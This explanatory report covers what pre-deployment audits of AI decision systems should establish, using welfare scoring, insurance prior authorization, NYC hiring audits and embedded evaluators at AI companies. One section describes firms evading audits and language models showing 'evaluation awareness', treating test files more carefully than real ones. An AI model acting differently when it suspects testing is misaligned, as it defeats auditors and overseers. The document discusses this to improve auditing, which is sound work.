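# What audits of AI decision systems should establish before deployment, and what transparency tools can show

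## Decision systems, audits and explanations

A decision system is software, together with the people and rules around it, that makes or steers decisions about individuals. Landlords, employers, courts, government agencies, insurers and police forces use AI this way, according to *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), an overview by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group. Some of the software uses a fairly old statistical method, a formula that turns facts about a person into a number. Newer systems use language models, the technology behind chatbots, which can read a whole file and write a recommendation. An audit checks such a system against what its makers and users claim for it. A pre-deployment audit finishes that check before the system affects anyone's benefits, treatment, job or pay.

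### A model that scores benefit applications

The city of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register describes how a welfare model it piloted in 2023 processes an application. When a resident applies for welfare, the software collects 15 data points about her, some from the population register (her address and housing situation) and some from the income department's own files (earlier benefits, assets, income). Developers fit this kind of model to past applications, and it combines the inputs into a score. If the score is above a set threshold, the application gets a label meaning "worth investigating".

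One enforcement employee then checks whether the labelled application merits an investigation, a second carries it out, and a third, in another department, grants or rejects the benefit. Applications without the label go straight to the income department, whose staff can still refer them for investigation. The model therefore doesn't reject applications itself, but it can lead to an investigation, which the city concedes is a nuisance even for residents who turn out to be entitled to the benefit.

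The objective of a system is the quantity that people train, instruct or pay it to increase or reduce. Amsterdam wanted to find unlawful applications, but no database records which ones are unlawful. The city had records of what happened to earlier applications, and the model learned which facts were associated with those that had needed further investigation. Such a record is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers care about. In medicine, health spending is a common proxy for health need. Proxies also reflect how staff worked in the past. If staff used to investigate one neighbourhood more readily than another, the records will contain more findings from that neighbourhood, whether or not its residents broke the rules more often.

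The remaining terms are easiest to see with numbers. Here are 1,000 invented applicants, grouped by score.

| Score | Applicants | Investigation warranted | Investigation not warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.30 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.10 | 250 | 25 | 225 |
| 0.025 | 600 | 15 | 585 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that warrant action, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The scores are calibrated, meaning that they match real frequencies. For example, of the 100 people with a score of 0.30, 30 warrant an investigation. Calibration alone does not make a model useful, because a model that gave all 1,000 people a score of 0.10 would also be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone choose among them.

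With the threshold at 0.20, the system flags the top two groups, 150 people. Of these, 60 warrant action and 90 are false positives, cases on which the system acts without warrant. Below the threshold are 40 false negatives, cases that warranted action and got none. Raising the threshold to 0.50 reduces false positives from 90 to 20 but increases false negatives from 40 to 70. The scores don't determine which threshold is better. Someone has to decide how many needless investigations are acceptable to avoid one missed case.

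Low base rates also make overall accuracy misleading. At a threshold of 0.20, the system classifies 870 of the 1,000 cases correctly, but a system that never flagged anyone would get 900 right. The system flags only one in ten blameless applicants, but there are so many of them that they make up 60% of the people flagged.

The table's two right-hand columns give the truth about everyone, including the 850 people below the threshold. But a real agency learns little about the people it never investigates, so it can count its false positives far more easily than its false negatives.

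### A language model that reads a treatment request

Many American health insurers require prior authorization, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving certain treatments. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 37% of large insurers reported using AI of some kind for prior authorization. Anthropic offers insurers a template for doing this work with its language model, Claude. Claude looks up the coverage rules, compares them with the patient's records and proposes a decision for the insurer to review.

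The template, Anthropic's *Prior Authorization Review Skill*, is a set of written instructions with a sample case in which a doctor wants to biopsy a patient's 1.2 cm lung nodule. The case file contains the request form, the doctor's notes, a CT report, laboratory results and lung function tests. Claude first checks the doctor's registration and the diagnosis and procedure codes against public databases, and searches for the coverage policy that applies. It then extracts the clinical facts, compares them with each of the policy's criteria, and recommends approving the request, denying it, or holding it until more documents arrive. After a reviewer confirms or overrides the recommendation, Claude drafts the letter to the doctor. Anthropic says the whole process takes under five minutes, compared with 30 to 60 for a person working alone.

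This route uses a written rubric instead of a threshold and has no exact equivalent of the benefit model's score. In the default version, an unregistered doctor, an invalid code or an unmet criterion leads to a denial, while insufficient evidence or a missing policy leads to a hold. Insurers can edit the rubric, and Anthropic's *How to use the Prior Auth Review sample skill with Claude* tells them to adapt the template to their own workflows, so two insurers with the same model may refuse different patients. If "acting" means refusing, a false positive here is refusing a treatment that met the rules, and a false negative is approving one that did not.

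How a recommendation affects a patient depends on the review and appeal process around it. Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, has run a pilot called WISeR in six states since January 2026, in which private companies use AI to help review treatment requests. EFF, which sued for records of the pilot, notes that the public knows little about the AI involved, so it may or may not include language models. The rules for reviewing requests are public, in the *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. A clinician must review a request before a company refuses it, and the refusal letter must explain the decision in detail. The doctor can then resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to speak with a clinician who knows the condition, or treat the patient anyway and appeal when the claim is denied.

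These later steps change outcomes a good deal. In Texas, the share of requests approved rose from about 62% at first to 84% after a physician's review, according to Washington Post figures cited in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. More than half of the requests that failed at first were therefore approved after review. Decisions can also be late. CMS told the New Jersey contractor in February that 459 cases still lacked a decision letter, some after 23 days, although the company had agreed to decide within three days. Hanson cautions in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the agency's letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. However, in feedback to CMS that EFF published, doctors described patients who were in pain while they waited.

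A human reviewer is a safeguard only if they actually examine the case. Mello and colleagues worry that when AI assembles the evidence and writes the summary, the reviewer starts with a notion of the right answer. They want insurers to attest that, for complex requests, a medical professional judges the file without an AI summary or a recommended denial. Amsterdam relied on written work instructions and staff training to counter automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too much. The presence of a person in the process is little evidence that either remedy works, so their effects need to be measured.

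### What an audit is and who performs it

*AI auditing* (2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with accountability as its purpose. Each part of that definition distinguishes an audit from a developer's ordinary testing, which is meant to improve a product. Developers choose the measure and can change it halfway, and nobody outside the team has to act on the result. An audit sets the claims before testing starts and informs a decision that somebody must answer for, such as whether to launch. Under this definition, a company's own staff can perform an audit if they are sufficiently separate from the people who built the system, or if the audit process is separate from the engineering.

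What an audit examines matters as much as who conducts it. *Checklist for AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell's guide for the European Data Protection Board, distinguishes the model, the system and the process. In the benefits case, the model is the formula, the system is the software that fetches the data and displays the label, and the process runs from the application form to the final letter. Developers mostly test the formula. Those tests would miss an outdated address in the population register or an employee who approves every flag without checking it, and either can send the wrong person to an investigator. Galdon Clavell therefore wants auditors to inspect the system where it runs, with the data and people involved. This is difficult before launch, when there are no real cases yet.

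Galdon Clavell also concedes that an audit starts from an existing system and so does not prompt anyone to ask whether the system should exist. Her checklist partly addresses that question, though, because it includes whether anyone compared the AI component with other options and whether the organisation recorded why it replaced the old procedure.

An audit cannot fully test a system before deployment if the system launches with unfinished software. According to records that EFF obtained, Innovaccer, the contractor for Ohio, warned CMS about a month before the Medicare pilot began that it would go live with software it had not fully tested. CMS kept the launch date. Innovaccer responded by automatically approving every request until the rest of the product was ready, which benefited patients in the short run.

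Auditors are usually labelled first, second or third party, but writers disagree about what "second party" means. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) reserves the term for the other side of a contract, such as a public agency that checks a product it is buying. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) uses it for consultants under contract to the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls an auditor hired by the audited organisation "external", and keeps "third-party" for those the organisation does not hire, including regulators, journalists and non-profits. *Outsider Oversight* would not count the journalists' work as an audit in the conventional sense.

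An auditor's access and independence depend partly on who performs the audit and who pays for it. The builder knows the system best but has the most to lose from a bad result. A buyer, such as a city or an insurer, can require access to the system in the contract, but may share the builder's wish to launch. An outside body has fewer conflicts of interest but usually gets less access. Laws that require an independent audit, as New York City's does for hiring software, still leave open who chooses the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for audits of the leading AI companies, calls for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, cooling-off periods for people moving between industry and audit work, and standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a friendly auditor. Those safeguards would suit an audit of a benefits model equally well.

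### Documents, reasons and inner workings

People use "transparency" to mean at least three things. One is documentation, such as register entries like Amsterdam's, or model cards, which are standard summaries of a model's purpose, training data, inputs and test results. Another is a reason for one decision, such as the explanation in a refusal letter. A third is knowledge of the internal steps by which the model gets from input to output.

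Having one of these does not guarantee the others. A resident can read all of Amsterdam's entry without learning why her own application was flagged. A Medicare patient may receive a detailed letter about a refusal, but EFF had to go to court for the contracts and test records behind the program. A system's inner workings can be even harder to understand. An auditor can read a short scoring formula line by line, but a language model consists of billions of numbers, and a developer can hand over all of them without anybody being able to say which ones led to a particular denial.

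Anthropic's template has Claude display a notice before and after every database lookup, and lists among the benefits that this "makes AI decision-making transparent and explainable". That is an overstatement, because the notices show which sources Claude consulted but not how it weighed the CT report against the coverage policy.

An explanation is faithful when it identifies what the decision really depended on, so that a reader can use it to predict what would change the decision. For example, a caseworker might be told that the benefit model flagged an applicant because of her assets. If that is faithful, the same application with smaller assets should score below the threshold. If the score drops only when someone changes the address, the explanation is unfaithful, however sensible it sounds to a caseworker who expects fraud to involve hidden savings. Faithfulness depends on the system's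 behaviour, not on whether the explanation fits the reader's expectations. A faithful explanation may well be less welcome, since a city would not want to state that it flagged an applicant because of where she lives.

Explanations can differ from the actual reasons for decisions, and the causes are ordinary. The inputs to a scoring model overlap. People with few assets tend to live in certain kinds of housing, for example, so a tool that attributes a score to individual inputs can attribute it to either assets or housing. A language model generates its reasons word by word, as it generates any other text, and its training favours answers that people rate highly. Most medical files lack something, so a plausible reason for refusal is nearly always available, whether or not it affected the recommendation. The order of work in Anthropic's template is another cause. Claude compares the evidence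 with the criteria before it recommends anything, but it drafts the letter only after the reviewer has confirmed or overridden the recommendation. If the reviewer turns an approval into a denial, Claude drafts the reasons for a decision that it did not propose.

Medicare allows unlimited resubmissions, so a doctor can roughly test the reason given for a refusal. If the letter cites a missing scan report, the doctor can send the report and change nothing else. An approval supports the stated reason. A second refusal for a different reason counts against it, though the first letter may have listed only one of several faults. Before deployment, an auditor can run the same test on hundreds of invented files, changing one fact at a time, without making any patient wait.

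## What the audit must show and the access it needs

An auditor can test whether a stated reason is faithful by changing one fact at a time in invented files, but a pre-deployment audit has to establish more. The auditor could find every refusal letter accurate and still not know whether the insurer refuses too many sick people, or whether the software tested is the same software that will process real files after deployment.

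### Six claims and what would refute them

The owner of a decision system should be able to defend six claims before launch. The last column of the table matters most, because a test provides evidence only if it could have failed.

| Claim | Main evidence | Access needed | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objective is right | Records of why the owner chose this target and what else they considered; a comparison of the proxy with a direct measure | Design papers, staff, outcome data | People with equal scores turn out to have very different needs |
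| Errors are tolerable for each affected group | False positives and false negatives by group, at the threshold the owner will use | Test cases with known right answers, and each person's group | One group's error rate exceeds the limit, or too many records lack group data to tell |
| Someone with authority knows and chose the trade-off between cost and welfare | The implied trade-off rate, and a signed decision accepting it | Scores, outcomes, budget forecasts, minutes | The measured rate differs from the approved one, or nobody approved any |
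| The decisive factors are known and legitimate | Decisions on pairs of files that differ in one fact | Many test queries, sometimes the model's internals | A decision changes with a fact that the rules exclude |
| Affected people can contest a decision | Mock appeals that start from a planted mistake | Letters, case files, the staff who hear appeals | The person appealing cannot find the mistake or get it corrected in time |
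| The audited version is the one that will run | A record of the exact model, instructions and settings, at the audit and at launch | The live system and its change log | A difference that nobody has retested |

One claim can fail while another holds. For example, a benefit model may predict past investigations equally well in every neighbourhood, even though those investigations are a poor proxy for unlawful applications.

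The implied trade-off rate is how much harm to people a system accepts per unit of cost saved or benefit gained, inferred from its decisions. Among the 1,000 invented benefit applicants, lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.20 finds 30 more cases that warrant investigation but also leads to investigations of 70 more blameless people, so the city accepts about 2.3 needless investigations for each extra case it finds. A city council might well agree to that rate. But if a programmer picked 0.20 because it looked reasonable, nobody with authority has agreed to the rate, and the claim fails even if the number is sensible.

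An auditor can test whether people can contest decisions by planting a mistake, such as a wrong figure for an applicant's savings, and asking a volunteer to get it corrected using only the decision letter and the phone number printed on it. Reading the appeals policy is much quicker but doesn't show whether the process works in practice.

The claim about versions is often not trivial for language models, because a recommendation on a treatment request depends on the model, the written instructions, the rubric and the coverage policies the model looks up. A change to any of these can change who gets treated, so an audit of Anthropic's prior authorization template doesn't cover an insurer's edited copy.

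### A written argument with a pass mark

Safety engineers call the document that ties such claims together a safety case. It starts from a specific conclusion, for example that this software may label welfare applications in this city for one year. It then breaks the conclusion into claims, gives evidence for each, and explains how the evidence supports the claim. A critic can then challenge a particular step rather than the overall impression the argument gives. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this in its review of one section of an Anthropic risk report, on the danger of the company's models automating research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and it published both its original review and an updated one, each with an appendix on how the two differ, so readers can see which objections led to changes.

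The owner should fix the pass marks before anyone sees results. When a launch date is near, people are more likely to accept a wrongful refusal rate of 7% against a limit of 5%. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a strict way to set pass marks in advance. A system receives five scores from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment with intended goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. It passes only if every score reaches a threshold that the regulator has set for that use. If every threshold is 70, a system with scores of 90, 85, 88, 92 and 60 fails, although its average is 83. That rule would suit the six claims in the table, since a good appeals process doesn't make up for a wrong objective.

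For safety-critical uses, Saparning also calls for the lower end of each score's margin of error to clear the threshold. This matters a lot for small groups. Suppose the system may wrongly refuse at most 5% of valid requests from any group. If it refuses 1 of 50 valid test requests from one group, the observed rate is 2%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be just over 10%, so the system fails. If it refuses 8 of 400, the observed rate is also 2%, but the true rate is unlikely to exceed 4%, so the system passes. An owner who tests few cases from a minority should have to test more before the system can pass.

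Saparning defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm but requires it to be high, so the formula works only if someone reverses the scale. More seriously, a score of 83 for "alignment" hides the judgments that a pass mark is supposed to expose. The number of wrongful refusals per 100 valid requests is easier to dispute because everyone knows what the auditor counted.

### New York City's Local Law 144

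New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, an audit law for hiring software, in July 2023. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice.

The audit's main statistic is the impact ratio. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing each by the higher rate gives an impact ratio of 1 for men and 0.8 for women. American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, so this software just meets the threshold. If it had advanced one fewer woman, the ratio would be 0.78, which is below the threshold.

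Local Law 144 doesn't adopt even that rule of thumb. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 satisfies the audit requirement by publishing the figure, though other anti-discrimination law still applies. The ratio compares how often groups advance. It doesn't measure how often the software rejects people who could do the job, so even a tool that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1.

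Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for the audits that employers had published by early November 2024 (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). They found 116, in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report says more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use software to track applicants. The companies without published audits did not necessarily break the law. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that the rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other judgments. Employers mostly decide for themselves whether they use a tool in one of these ways.

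Of the audits, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for far more people than they had it for. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference this could make. They assumed that all the unidentified applicants belonged to one group, and then that the software had rejected or selected every one of them:

$$\frac{\text{selected}}{\text{known}+\text{missing}} \;\le\; \text{selection rate} \;\le\; \frac{\text{selected}+\text{missing}}{\text{known}+\text{missing}}$$

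The example above might also include 20 applicants of unrecorded sex. If all 20 were women and the software rejected them, women's selection rate was 40/120, or 0.33, and their impact ratio was 0.67. If all 20 were women and the software advanced them, the rate was 60/120 and the ratio was 1. The published 0.8 is therefore compatible with both a clear violation of the four-fifths rule and equal selection rates. In the real audits that disclosed how many applicants lacked data, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under this kind of extreme assumption. Even when Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, 28% could have been.

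Even the reported numbers were less reassuring than some vendors suggested. Slightly over half of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, always in a breakdown by race or by race and sex combined. One auditor declared that tools "passed" although most applicants' demographic data was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor gave a failing result.

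The law lets auditors use "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants to analyse. A new tool has no applicants before launch, so the pre-launch audit, which matters most, will rest on test data unless the auditor can pool data from other employers. The law sets no standard for test data. Sixteen percent of the reports used it, and some of those were nearly useless. In at least one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores are unrelated to race or sex, so an audit based on them will find little bias in any tool. In another, the data produced equal selection rates for every group.

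In audits based on real applicants, readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the company that posted the audit, because auditors may pool data from many employers. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue probably included results of the same underlying analyses. For tools that score candidates, the law has auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers set their own thresholds. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. If the employer then interviews only the top 20, and they are 15 men and 5 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

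The audits also gave no version numbers to show whether a tool had changed from one year's audit to the next. So Local Law 144 produces partial evidence that errors are tolerable for each group, but hardly any evidence for the other five claims. The law also omits age, disability and pregnancy.

Enforcement was also weak. In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, city officials had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. City officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the right department.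 *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, also reports that the city's documentation was incomplete. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which conducted a fifth of the audits whose reports Gerchick and colleagues collected, so they have an interest in how strictly the city reads such reports. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

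### The European Union's postponed requirements

The EU's AI Act requires considerably more before a system goes into use. For systems it classes as high-risk, the Act provides for conformity assessments, which check the product against the Act's requirements. Some organisations that deploy these systems must also assess their effects on fundamental rights. According to *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026), this involves setting out the context of use, identifying the affected groups, assessing the risks and arranging ways to reduce harm and put mistakes right. The Act encourages organisations to involve the affected groups "where appropriate" but does not require it in every case.

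None of these duties is in force yet for high-risk systems. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers uses such as hiring and public benefits, and the later one covers AI built into regulated products. Even then, providers will carry out their own conformity assessments for most of the listed uses, so the audit will often be a first-party check. Saparning objects that these assessments are document-based and occasional, which makes it hard to verify afterwards that a running system still complies. The risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, includes a decision on whether to go ahead with a system at all, but the framework is voluntary.

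### What each kind of access can reveal

With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's internals, such as the scoring formula or the activations (the numbers a neural network computes while it processes an input). With access to documents and staff, the auditor can read design papers, budgets, training materials and minutes, and conduct interviews.

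Black-box access is enough to measure errors on test cases, and it can help a great deal in finding the decisive factors. Amsterdam's benefit model used 15 data points. If each had only two possible values, a computer could try all 32,768 combinations in an afternoon. A language model that reads a patient's medical file has no such list of inputs, so an auditor has to guess which facts to vary and may miss the decisive one.

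White-box access leaves auditors less to guess about a simple model, because they can read how much weight the formula gives to an address. It also lets them test parts of a system separately, according to Gerchick and colleagues. Companies often refuse it to protect trade secrets. As a compromise, auditors could run any test they like through a remote connection without seeing or copying the model's parameters, an idea Gerchick and colleagues take from Casper and others. Local Law 144 does not specify any level of access, and the published audits rarely reported what access the auditors had.

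Neither kind of technical access reveals why an organisation built the system, what it expected to save or how it rewards employees who follow the system's output. Auditors need access to documents and people to learn this, and outsiders in the United States have sometimes had to sue to get it.

Patients' families are suing the insurer UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth over nH Predict, a program that the plaintiffs say the companies used to deny care in nursing facilities. The surviving claims are contractual and concern plan documents that promised clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict to make those decisions. On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (2026) on what the companies had to hand over.

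| The companies must produce | The companies may withhold |
|---|---|
| Papers on how nH Predict works, its development goals and whether they designed it to supplant physicians | The data, rules and source code behind it |
| Projected savings on care after hospital stays | The medical guidelines behind it |
| Evaluations, pay and discipline of staff who make care recommendations | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |
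| Papers of the company's internal AI Review Board, and its members' names | General figures on the company's value, revenue and profits |

The order shows which of the six claims each kind of access serves, although the judge was deciding what was relevant to the contract claims, not what a good audit needs. The plaintiffs may learn who set the objective, what savings the companies expected and whether anyone with authority reviewed the software, but they will not be able to test which facts about a patient change its output. The order also came more than two years after the plaintiffs filed the case in 2023, when UnitedHealth had already used nH Predict for about four years. An agency or insurer that buys such a system can instead write the left-hand column into the purchase contract.

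### How a firm can pass with a system it does not run

An audited firm controls what the auditor sees and can exploit this in several ways. The crudest is to recognise the auditor's queries and answer them with a more lenient system. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars until 2015, using software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Test files for a decision system can be easy to spot because they arrive in a batch, from one account, about patients with no history. A firm can also keep the same system but choose flattering evidence. Gerchick and colleagues mention "discrimination-hacking", selecting data or models until a bias measure looks good. If the impact ratio varies by chance from month to month, a firm can submit the best month's figure.

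Another difficulty is that a language model may detect that it is being tested, even if nobody at the firm intended it to. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour, and its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" as one reason tests of a finished model fall short. For example, a model might treat an invented patient file more carefully than a real one if the invented file reads like an exam question.

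Godinot and colleagues, in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), studied a firm that must keep its answers to the auditor's questions but can otherwise change the model. They proved that if the model is flexible enough to fit any data, no way of choosing the questions beats random sampling for estimating a gap between groups. Large modern models are roughly that flexible. An auditor with only black-box access therefore has to rely on sample size and on evidence that the firm cannot tailor.

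Replaying real decisions provides some evidence that the live system matches the audited one. The auditor collects decision letters from applicants instead of from the firm, runs the same files through the audited copy and looks for mismatches. If the two systems differ in 10% of cases, 30 randomly chosen decisions would all match only about 4% of the time (0.9^30). If they differ in 1% of cases, the auditor would need about 300 decisions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mismatch. A language model can also give different decisions on the same file, so the auditor should first run the audited copy several times to see how often that happens. Because replay needs real decisions, it usually requires a pilot.

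A cryptographic hash can help show before launch whether a file has changed since the audit. It is a short code computed from the file, and altering the file changes the code. Saparning would tie each deployment certificate to hashes of the evidence behind it. The model, its instructions and its settings can be hashed too, and if the hashes on the live machine match those from the audit, the files are the same. Somebody still has to check the live machine and confirm that it doesn't pass some cases to another machine.

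Auditors can also write an analysis and have the firm run it on its own records, returning only the totals. This protects patients' privacy because their names stay with the firm, and it tests past decisions instead of files the auditor invented. The firm could alter the records first. To make that harder, the auditor can ask the firm to hash the records before it sees the analysis, then compare a few of them with letters that patients hold. A firm might still cheat, but it would have to falsify records without knowing what the auditor would count.

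Auditors who work inside the firm can read the change log, ask an engineer why half the traffic goes to a different server, and watch what happens to a flagged case.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the largest AI companies began trying such arrangements in autumn 2026. Their evaluators look for dangerous behaviour in general-purpose models, not wrongful benefit decisions, but a city or insurer that let auditors examine its system would face similar questions about access, pay and publication.

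On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but considers some of the relevant information dangerous or commercially sensitive, so evaluators see it and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have workspace and company equipment. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require redactions.

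METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

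A committee of the British Parliament then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 in a letter titled *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She refused to supply the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", calling it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment, though that is better than having to trust Anthropic's. The case for such secrecy is weaker for most decision systems. A city that publishes how often its benefit model is wrong gives nothing away to a competitor, although it might reasonably withhold details that would help people evade checks.

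OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On November 16, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI, with "scoped rules of access", investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes six weeks on site reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own tests.

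Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. The AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the choice of evaluators and the investigations but agrees that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. Apollo Research's agreement allows it to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, a term that deserves copying elsewhere. If Local Law 144 auditors had used a right like that, readers would at least know which of them worked from random numbers.

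It is also unsettled who should pay evaluators. Anthropic also has an agreement with the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the firm that will evaluate it, and that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

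### Wider questions and narrower checks

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that better access would achieve little if the audit examines the wrong things. They write that an audit that begins after an institution has chosen the objective "may certify an unequal policy with impressive technical documentation". They want every consequential audit to establish who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can contest the result. A system can save an agency money by shifting delay, paperwork and appeals onto applicants, and they want auditors to treat these burdens, which ordinary tests leave out, as part of the system's performance. They also want affected communities to have a say in the objective before deployment, instead of only a way to report harm afterwards.

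There is a good case for keeping audits narrower. Auditors have no special authority to decide whether a city should investigate welfare applicants at all, and two honest auditors with the same file could reach opposite verdicts, so a firm could choose the one whose politics it liked. A claim such as "the system wrongly refused fewer than 2% of valid requests in each age group, on these 2,000 files" leaves much less room for this, because another team can rerun the test. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, similarly said of the METR arrangement that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

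Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about audits before there is anything an auditor could check. She writes that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about safety that others can cleanly verify or falsify, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might undermine human control. Decision systems are easier to check, because error rates and the number of days an appeal takes are well-understood quantities. But such measures may not be enough. The impact ratio used in Local Law 144 is precise and easy to recalculate, but it doesn't show whether a tool rejects good candidates.

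Much of what Ragnedda and Ruiu ask for can also be a narrow check. Records can show who approved the objective, which alternatives they considered, how much they expected to save and who would receive the savings. The Lokken order requires UnitedHealth to produce roughly that kind of document. An auditor might report, for instance, that an insurer never compared its software with hiring more nurses to review requests, and that all the projected savings came from shorter stays. A regulator, a court or an elected council should decide whether that is acceptable.

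## Checking the objective and who profits from each decision

Minutes and budgets can show who chose a system's objective and what they hoped to save. To find out whether the objective is right, an auditor also needs data about the people affected. The check has four steps:

1. Write down what the owner wants to achieve for people, without looking at which data happen to be available.
2. Find the training label, which is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, and the payment rule, which determines what the vendor earns money for.
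3. List the situations in which the system could do well on the label, or the vendor could earn more, while people end up no better off.
4. Look for those situations in real records and count them.

Amsterdam's benefit model, for example, was trained on past investigations, which are an uncertain guide to which applications are unlawful. The city could test the model by investigating a random sample of applications, regardless of score, and checking whether unlawful ones are more common among those with high scores. This would put some innocent applicants through an investigation, so the sample should be no larger than the comparison needs.

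The payment rule needs its own check, because a vendor with a perfectly good model may still earn more by making bad decisions.

### An algorithm that predicted spending instead of need

Some US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose which patients should get extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues studied it in a 2019 *Science* paper. As Ragnedda and Ruiu recount, the algorithm predicted each patient's future health care costs rather than medical need. Predicting costs must have looked sensible to the people who chose it, because hospitals have cost data on everyone and sick people cost more on average.

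Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients to whom the algorithm had given the same score. The Black patients were considerably sicker, although the two groups would have been about equally sick if the score had measured need. The health care system had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so a Black patient had to be sicker to reach the same predicted cost. Selecting patients by a closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of those chosen for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, a difference of 288 places in a programme of 1,000.

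This algorithm was, in Ragnedda and Ruiu's words, "competently predicting the wrong thing". It would have passed an accuracy test, because such a test compares a model's predictions with the outcome its developers chose. Suppose each chronic illness leads to $2,500 of spending a year for a white patient but only $2,000 for a Black patient, and a model predicts spending perfectly. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000, white patients get in with four illnesses, while Black patients need five. Even separate accuracy tests for each race would find no errors. Removing race from the inputs wouldn't necessarily help, since the difference is already in the spending records.

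An auditor can find this kind of problem only with a second measure that doesn't come from spending, such as the number of chronic illnesses. That number is also a proxy, because a doctor has to diagnose an illness before it enters the record, so patients who rarely see a doctor look healthier than they are. The comparison is therefore worth repeating with other measures, such as laboratory results, and the answer is worth treating with caution if it depends on the measure.
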